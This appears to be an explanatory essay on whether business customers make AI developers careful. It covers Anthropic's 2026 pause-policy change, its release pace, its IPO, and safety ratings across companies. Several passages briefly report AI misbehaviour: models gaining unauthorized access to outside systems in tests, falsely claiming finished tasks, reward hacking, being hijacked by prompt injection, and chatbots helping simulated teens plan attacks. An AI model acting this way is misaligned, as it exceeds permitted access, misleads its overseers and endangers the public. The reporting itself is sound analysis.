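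The customers who objected to Anthropic's storage rule didn't ask the company to stop looking for misuse. Anthropic says companies, which have long monitored their own employees, now want help monitoring agents. Eight members of a group that represents security chiefs at large American banks helped set the requirements. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the requirements covered who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. The customers also got control of their audit records.

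Companies have good reason to want models that resist prompt injection, since a hijacked agent could leak their secrets. On an external test of such attacks, Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far. It was also less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task. These improvements benefit the buyer and, to some extent, everyone else. They support part of Daniela Amodei's claim that customers reward careful companies.

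Most of this testimony comes from Anthropic's own announcement, which quotes only satisfied partners. The companies' behaviour is more informative. When regulated firms had to choose between Anthropic's most capable public model, which stored their data, and an older one that did not, many put confidentiality first and went without the better model, because clients and regulators would hold them responsible for a leak.

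Buyers who ask for a reliable model can also mean different things. A bank may want fewer invented facts, while the Pentagon told the court it feared a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. Training a model to make fewer mistakes helps both, but training it never to refuse would please customers like the Pentagon while removing a protection for people who had no part in the contract.

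## Anthropic's release pace and its changed pause commitment in 2026

Critics say the remaining pressure is to move quickly, since business customers can switch to a better model. In 2026 Anthropic released new Claude models about once a month and withdrew a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. It also withheld one model from the public, paused some of its training and asked the whole industry to slow down.

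### What Amodei said about commercial pressure

In February 2026 Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", according to the transcript Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel had asked whether programming tools really make engineers faster, not about safety, and had mentioned a study in which developers felt more productive with AI but got less done. Amodei answered that Anthropic had no time to fool itself. He said the pressure came from having to survive economically while keeping the company's values, and from trying to keep growing revenue tenfold each year, but he did not mention customers pressing for anything. He added that Anthropic's safety work, which he thinks is more extensive than its rivals', made things harder.

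Some of this pressure comes from ambition. Earlier in the interview, Amodei said Anthropic was doing everything it could to grow 20 or 30 times a year instead of ten. But he also said that a developer must order computing a year or two ahead, and that it goes bankrupt if it orders enough for tenfold growth and grows only fivefold. Anthropic therefore ordered less than its most hopeful forecast would justify. He added that the company could rely on its revenue because enterprise customers are "less fickle" than consumers, though he said in the same interview that the pressure was intense.

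Fortune connected the remark to an earlier one, when Amodei said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". A week after the article, Anthropic rewrote its best-known safety commitment.

### The promise to pause and what replaced it

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more capable faster than its safety procedures could keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026),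 by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment, and notes that Anthropic kept it through three later versions.

Anthropic never announced a pause under this rule, but the rule affected what it built. To meet the third level, which it activated in May 2025, the company developed classifiers that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined.

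Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses training or release | No general promise to pause |
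| Safeguards | One set, which Anthropic requires of itself | One list that Anthropic will follow whatever others do, and a more ambitious list for the whole industry |
| Plans for stronger models | Mostly undefined higher levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that don't bind the company |
| Reporting | No regular schedule | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

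The new version gives outsiders more to read and criticize. Anthropic must describe in its Risk Reports any gap between its own practice and its advice to the industry, but it no longer has to stop when it falls short. It also said that its models at the time did not yet require outside review, though it was running trials of such review.

### Whether customers, competitors or policy explain the change

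In its post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, none of them about customers. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so few were likely to make other developers follow similar rules. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the hardest requirements. As an example, it cited the research organization RAND's judgment that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

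The difficulty with thresholds comes partly from the release pace. Anthropic explained that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests no longer show whether the models are dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A developer that released models less often would have more time to learn what each one can do. Anthropic presented the difficulty as a problem with the science of testing, but its own and its rivals' release schedules make it worse.

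According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world much safer. Customers matter indirectly. Falling behind hurts Anthropic partly because its buyers would go elsewhere, and a company that relied on consumer subscriptions could lose users in the same way.

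The timing also counts against the idea that Anthropic was simply giving customers what they wanted. Version 3.0 dropped a rule whose burden depended on what Anthropic's rivals did. Two days after it was published, Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand to remove two limits from the company's contracts. Anthropic had written that the safeguards for the third level came at "reasonable costs" to its operations, but that this might not remain true at higher levels.

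### How critics read the change

The newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (itbb, 2026) argues that Anthropic loosened the policy in steps and that "every step happened at a higher valuation". In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with descriptions, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, then to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy in the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

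The ratings are useful evidence that the rules became harder to check. The valuations prove little, because Anthropic's value rose so steadily that almost anything it did coincided with a higher valuation. Investors would still have had a reason to welcome the change, because a binding promise to stop training is awkward to explain to people buying shares, and Anthropic filed its draft prospectus just over three months later. Nobody has published evidence that investors asked for the change.

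Others argued about whether Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that refers to Anthropic as "we" but gives personal views, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a company tying its own hands. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of the post, a reader quotes an earlier explanation of such commitments, which included delaying development "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The reader thinks it would be odd for that to have meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". In another LessWrong discussion, under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, commenters discuss a remark they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI catastrophe,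 that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy.

Both sides can be right about the text, since Anthropic kept a way out but many readers reasonably took the pledge to mean that it would stop even if others didn't. Such a pledge only helps against commercial pressure if it holds when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic removed it before it had ever led the company to pause.

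### The Claude models released in 2026

The table lists the main Claude models of the year. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Public |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring | Selected organizations |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Between February and July | Public |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Public, with extra classifiers |
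| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Approved organizations |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June | Public |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Public |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Public, with extra classifiers |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | Approved organizations |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Public |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | Public |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Public, with extra classifiers |
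| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Approved organizations |

Anthropic made seven public launches from June to November. Fable 5.1 came twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Opus 5.5 came about two months after Opus 5. At that rate, an extra month of testing would take up a third to a half of the time between versions.

Launches vary in risk. A minor update may differ little from the model it replaces, and Anthropic used some of these updates to improve safeguards. But the pace of releases leaves managers less time for important decisions. Amodei told Patel he worried that some critical choice would reach him as a half-page memo with two minutes to decide. He had also found it harder to be directly involved in training and launching models as Anthropic grew.

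### How business customers speed up and slow down releases

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that releasing more capable models is essential to winning customers and increasing revenue, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter supports this. thezvi blames the slowdown mainly on the quality of its models, writing that people disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expects growth to recover with Opus 5.5, at least until OpenAI releases its next models.

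The slowdown was mild by most standards. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.58 billion in 2025. To grow tenfold again, it would need $45.8 billion in 2026, and it had $33.2 billion by the end of September. It could earn 25% less in the fourth quarter than in the third and still reach that total. Its annual run rate was near $10 billion at the start of the year and is less certain to grow tenfold, to about $100 billion. thezvi quotes someone who bet against it and now gives himself a 30% chance of winning.

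Anthropic earned about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. If a new model raised sales by a hypothetical 10%, delaying its release by a month would lose about $560 million. Anthropic could afford to lose many times that amount, but the loss would show in a single quarter's results, and some customers might not come back if a rival released a better model that month.

Large businesses also want stability. Amodei told Patel that big companies adopt a product many months later than individual developers and young start-ups, because lawyers must approve it, security staff must check it and someone must set it up for thousands of employees. Companies that have adapted their instructions to one model don't want it to change without warning. An AI company can satisfy them and still release quickly by selling the new model alongside the old one. When banks and law firms rejected Fable's storage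 rule, for example, they could keep using an older Claude. Demand for stability therefore slows the withdrawal of old models much more than the launch of new ones. It did delay one change this year, when Anthropic gave Enterprise administrators extra time before switching their staff to Claude Code's automatic permission checks.

Anthropic's plans could quicken the pace further. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is to have its models help build their successors, and that it will lose to rivals if this fails. Anthropic warned in the filing that AI could then advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News reports that Anthropic also warned that a model could pass on flaws to the next one that would be hard to detect or repair.

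### Times when Anthropic held back

In the spring Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which Amodei said came at some commercial cost. The restriction on models this capable ended in June, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on public sale with extra classifiers. The company had used the months in between to let defenders repair software vulnerabilities of the kind Mythos Preview could find.

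Anthropic also stopped some work in the summer, after its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. On 31 August it announced that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside companies and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It released Fable 5.1 the next day, though the pause may have delayed models that were still in training.

Anthropic disclosed a longer delay in its prospectus. It waited more than a month before training a new base model, the basis for later products, while it improved its defences against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth.

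This delay is better evidence than a promise, because Anthropic gave up time at the start of a project, when no outsider would have noticed if it had gone ahead. But the precaution also protected the company, since a thief who copied the weights could sell the model to a rival as well as misuse it. The summer pause is harder to explain by self-interest alone, though Anthropic had embarrassing incidents to answer for. Mythos Preview is the clearest case of the company giving up sales to protect people who were not its customers.

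### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In June, days after filing for its share sale, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by stressing how dangerous they are.

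Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his view that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make the models safer. According to thezvi, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will not slow down alone.

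The case for waiting on rivals depends on how quickly customers would leave a company that paused. If three developers each run a 1% risk of causing a disaster in a given month, the chance that at least one does is about 3%. If one stops for the month and nothing else changes, the chance falls to about 2%. But if its customers move to the other two, and the extra money and use raise each rival's risk to 1.5%, the chance returns to about 3%. If Anthropic's customers are as loyal as Amodei's "less fickle" suggests, it could reduce the risk somewhat by pausing alone.

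Hindustan Times reported that on the first day of trading he pledged to take as long as safety requires. The pledge did not depend on what rivals do. Taken literally, it restores the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but without the thresholds that would let outsiders tell when it applies.

### The share sale

Anthropic confidentially filed a draft for its initial public offering in June and set the final price on 18 November at $83 a share, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. About $79.4 billion of that went to Anthropic. The banks that arranged the sale can buy another 147 million shares, which would bring the total to $93.5 billion, Moran reports.

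Buyers wanted nearly seven times as many shares as were available in Anthropic's IPO, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. The sale included a private placement of $26 billion, of which Nvidia agreed to take $10 billion. OpenAI, which has more consumer revenue than Anthropic, has not gone public. Sam Altman said it had postponed its listing to deal with safety concerns, Business Today reports.

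The money removes most of the danger Amodei described in February. Anthropic must keep growing because it still owes very large sums for computing, but a slow quarter can no longer put it out of business, so it can wait a month for a safety test.

Public investors may also want different things from the company. The research firm Forrester expected the sale to force Anthropic to choose between ambitious development, perhaps at a loss, and results that please shareholders. It predicted that Anthropic would make Claude Code cheaper to run before making it more capable, which would slow the race a little. If shareholders instead judge each quarter by sales growth, they will want new models sooner.

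Anthropic described these conflicts in its prospectus, which made it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't told safety could cost them money. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company admits it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may get them wrong.

### What the founders and the trust can protect

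Anthropic describes its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The founders' voting majority and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the directors, are meant to protect that purpose. Kingston (2026), a professor of business ethics, notes that directors chosen by the trust have formed a majority only since 14 April.

These arrangements settle some disputes better than others.

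| Dispute | Who prevails |
|---|---|
| Shareholders want faster releases, and the founders refuse | The founders |
| The trust wants to slow down, and the founders refuse | The trust's directors have a majority on the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| The founders and the trust both want to hurry | Nobody in the company can stop them |
| Customers leave for a faster rival | No vote can prevent it |

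Jarvis (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that shareholders may find it difficult to replace its directors and managers. A Los Angeles Times columnist objects in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* that shareholders will have no voice at all, and is unsure what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety. thezvi reads the filing as meaning that the founders would win if enough employees backed them. He calls the trust a good governance body but not a safety body.

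The founders' control lasts until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. Until then, much depends on their judgement, and they are shareholders too. Each planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the offering and keep a stake worth more than $18 billion, which rose to over $25 billion at the opening price. The Los Angeles Times columnist recalls that Google also went public with a high-minded motto, "Don't be evil". Google's founders had kept control of the votes as well, and seven years after the offering the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of deceiving users about their privacy.

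## Safety records of companies with different sources of revenue

Anthropic, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are AI developers that sell mainly to businesses. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and OpenAI sells to consumers, businesses and advertisers. If selling to businesses is enough to make a developer careful, Mistral and Cohere should have good safety records.

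### How outsiders rate safety practices

The broadest current rating of AI companies' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Because competition may reward profit over safety, the institute wants poor practices to damage a company's reputation.

The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff collected company documents, news reports and test results, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave letter grades in the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each of six areas and then across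 the areas.

| Area (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− | F |
| Current harms (9) | B− | C | C | D− | F | F |
| Safety policies (4) | B− | C+ | C | C− | D | F |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C− | D+ | F | F |
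| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D | D− |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, but its 2.66 was only a C+. No company scored above a D+ for "existential safety", which means plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

Companies get credit in the index for publishing information. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The five companies that answered took the top five places. xAI had answered before but didn't this time, and it fell from fourth to seventh. This pattern doesn't prove that the grades are unfair, because careful companies may be more willing to answer questions. Leaving out the information-sharing area also doesn't change the order of the six companies in the table. But the experts relied on published evidence in the other areas too, and the institute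 acknowledges that it often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one, or check whether what companies report is true.

A second rating covers only companies' written policies for dangerous capabilities, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it measures them, how it reduces them, and who in the company is responsible. A definite promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its rivals would have scored 51%.

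These SaferAI researchers judged only whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. xAI, for example, promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report. A draft of its policy had set limits on dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattacks. The final version, published a month after the model's release, had no such limits.

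### Seven companies compared

| Company | Main revenue | Published policy for dangerous capabilities | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Score for the policy, Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Businesses | Yes | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| Mistral | Businesses | No, as of June 2026 | F (0.33) | None to rate |
| Cohere | Businesses | Yes | Not rated | 8% |
| OpenAI | Consumers until recently, now businesses | Yes | C (2.28) | 33% |
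| Google | Advertising | Yes | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | Advertising | Yes | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| xAI | Advertising and subscriptions | Yes | F (0.65) | 16% |

Anthropic's 34% is for the version of its policy that still contained the promise to pause, because Stelling and colleagues finished before the company replaced that version in February 2026. The grade in the next column reflects the change, which the experts criticized.

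Stelling and colleagues rate Meta a point above Google, but the Future of Life Institute rates Google well above Meta. Meta's policy makes more definite commitments, but Google publishes more safety research and more detailed reports on its models. Someone could therefore choose a rating to argue either that advertising companies are careless or that they are not.

xAI's revenue is also hard to classify, because its owner, SpaceX, leases computers to Anthropic. That is business revenue, but it gives xAI no reason to build Grok any differently.

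Selling to organizations can lower a company's grade. The July edition added an indicator for military use, and the experts criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. When interviewers asked Dario Amodei about Claude's possible role in one strike, which reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used it and that the use did not break Anthropic's rules, because a human had made the final decision. OpenAI, Google and Meta have dropped their bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral are seeking it, so a company's usual customers don't predict whether it will sell to armed forces.

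### Mistral and Cohere

Mistral came last in the July index, with an F in five areas out of six. At a 2024 summit in Seoul it promised to publish a safety policy, but two years later it had not. The experts found that its leaders play down extreme risks from AI and sometimes dismiss them. Mistral's poor grade also reflects its models' results on the safety benchmarks, which were much worse than those of most others.

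Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and change. It told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit the way it develops AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted the company "many, many times" and received no answer to the survey.

Mistral has a point, because a developer that has given away a model can't watch how people use it, block a dangerous question or withdraw it. The institute also counts whether users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. But a developer of open models can still test them for dangerous abilities before release and say in advance what result would stop a release. Nvidia releases open models and has such a policy, though it scored only 16%. The three Chinese companies in the index also release open models, and all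 scored higher than Mistral.

Open models suit some business customers very well. A bank that refused to let Anthropic store its conversations could run a downloaded model on its own computers, where the developer wouldn't see them. So a company that sells to such customers has a commercial reason to release models that it can't control afterwards. Gray Swan, a safety start-up, began publishing tests of AI agents in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Hidden instructions took control of one open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, thinks that companies hosting an open model themselves will want to know that it behaves well by default. If enough of them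 check, they could push open developers to make safer models.

Cohere has a policy, but it received the lowest score of the twelve. The policy leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that act or copy themselves beyond human control, because Cohere considers the research on those risks immature. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Cohere emphasizes risks in particular fields, while most developers concentrate on catastrophes. This emphasis may be sensible for a company whose customers worry about errors in their own line of work. It is also what one would expect if business buyers pay mainly for protection from harm to themselves.

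Cohere's models are not among the most capable, which is presumably why the Future of Life Institute doesn't rate the company. A company whose models could not help anyone build a weapon needs a less elaborate safety policy than Anthropic does. Stelling and colleagues made no allowance for this, so Cohere's 8% may partly reflect how far its models are behind those of the leading developers.

The scores of the other companies in the study also don't support the idea that business customers make a developer careful. Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell mostly to businesses, scored 18% and 16%. With Anthropic and Cohere included, the scores range from 8% to 34%, and the two advertising companies fall in the middle of that range.

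Anthropic's leaders could accept all this and still defend a weaker claim. Amodei has said that his choice of customers leaves him with fewer conflicts to fight. He has not said that it would make anyone careful who didn't want to be. On that view, Mistral had the same freedom as Anthropic and used it differently. This position is reasonable, but it implies that a company's safety record depends mainly on its leaders' intentions. The ratings also provide little evidence on the narrower claim about flattery and attention, since none of the 37 indicators directly measures either.

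### A test of ten chatbots

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test what ten chatbots would tell teenagers, which grades for companies' policies don't measure. It published the results in March 2026. The researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union website, says some accounts were based in the United States and others in Ireland.

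In each scenario, the supposed boy first made his intentions fairly plain. ASIS International reports that the prompts contained clues such as racist remarks or language from online groups of men who hate women. beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, a summary of the group's findings, says he then asked about places to attack and weapons to use. The researchers recorded whether each answer helped or refused, and whether it tried to discourage him.

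Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Character.AI also encouraged violence in seven cases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half of the time, and only Claude regularly tried to talk the user out of violence, in 76% of its answers.

AI Productivity, a less authoritative website, reports that Claude refused 68% of the time and that the chatbots gave 720 answers in total. If each chatbot gave 72, Claude refused about 49 times and discouraged violence about 55 times, so in at least six answers it argued against the attack without refusing outright. The site puts refusals at 18.9% of all answers, or about 136. Claude and My AI must have accounted for at least 86 of them, so the other eight chatbots together refused less than 9% of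 the time. But Claude didn't refuse in almost a third of its answers, and some of those may have been useful to an attacker.

Gizmodo thought the study limited in scope and statistical rigour. Seventy-two answers per chatbot are enough to distinguish Claude from Meta AI, but not to rank chatbots with similar results. The developers have since changed their models. Meta said it had immediately fixed the problem, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*.

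Claude's result is good evidence that Anthropic protects people who never bought anything from it, since the likely victims of an attack aren't its customers. But no company would cancel its contract because Claude refused to help a boy attack his school, so the test doesn't show what Anthropic does when a safeguard would reduce its sales.

The other results don't correspond to the companies' sources of revenue. Snap, which owns Snapchat, makes most of its money from advertising, and its chatbot was the only one besides Claude that usually refused. Microsoft sells mostly to businesses, but its Copilot was among the eight that usually helped.

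### OpenAI as its business sales grew

OpenAI is a more useful case than any ranking because the same company's mix of customers has changed. Consumers used to supply most of its revenue, but businesses did by the autumn of 2026, according to Greg Brockman. If a larger share of business revenue made a developer more careful, OpenAI's safety practices should have improved over that period.

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the winter 2025 edition of the index to C in July 2026. The fall means little, because the new score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute had also added an indicator for serious incidents between the two editions, and OpenAI's incidents include a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The experts graded OpenAI in June, before Brockman's remark.

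The details in the index are mixed. OpenAI overtook Anthropic in risk assessment because it tested for more kinds of danger and used more varied outside testers. But many of OpenAI's staff had been using the model internally for some time before outside testing finished. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule their safety advisory group, and its revised safety policy lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions.

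Other developers loosened their policies in much the same way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that experts found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Google and Meta depend on advertising, Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and OpenAI was moving from consumers to businesses. Competition among them explains the shared retreat better than their sources of revenue do.

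In December, thezvi noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company in some form. Anthropic had promised the same in September. Amodei hopes developers will copy each other's precautions in what he calls a race to the top, and a developer could do this with any mix of customers.

Gray Swan's tests offer somewhat better support for the idea that business customers improve a developer's models. They include a test of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task properly. Reward hacking directly harms an employer who pays for a coding agent. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that compete hardest for programmers, had the seven models with the lowest rates, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. The rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and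 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, iAfrica reports.

The gap may have other causes. Gemini 3.8 Flash is smaller and cheaper than the top models, and Google's larger models were the best at resisting hidden instructions, which business buyers care about just as much. Gray Swan began publishing only this month, so nobody can compare OpenAI's current models on these tests with those it made when most of its income came from consumers.

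### Other differences between the companies

Even with a perfect measure of safety, it would be hard to draw conclusions from so few companies. The institute grades six of the companies in the table, and two of those sell mainly to businesses. If source of revenue were unrelated to safety, one of those two would still come first a third of the time, so Anthropic's first place is very weak evidence of a link.

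The founders of these companies also chose their customers and their safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, when it had very little revenue, so its current volume of sales to businesses can't have caused the policy. At most, the prospect of selling to businesses made the policy easier to adopt.

Founders can keep this influence for a long time. The New Republic reports that Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.4% of the votes at Meta while owning 13.4% of its shares by value. Anthropic's founders also hold a majority of votes. Neither company has to adopt the safety policy its other shareholders prefer, and Zuckerberg's priorities may explain Meta's D+ as much as its reliance on advertisers does.

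The three companies with the best grades also make some of the most capable models. Their models have more dangerous abilities to test for, and the companies have more money to spend on testing and are watched closely by journalists and governments. Mistral's models have fewer such abilities, and the company has less money and gets less scrutiny. A company in its position might publish little about safety whether it sold to businesses or consumers.

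Laws increasingly require publication as well. California requires large developers to publish a safety policy and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, and the European Union's code of practice has a similar provision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued or expanded their policies as the legal deadlines approached. Because publication is becoming a legal duty for the largest developers, whoever their customers are, a published policy is becoming a weaker sign of what a company has chosen to do.
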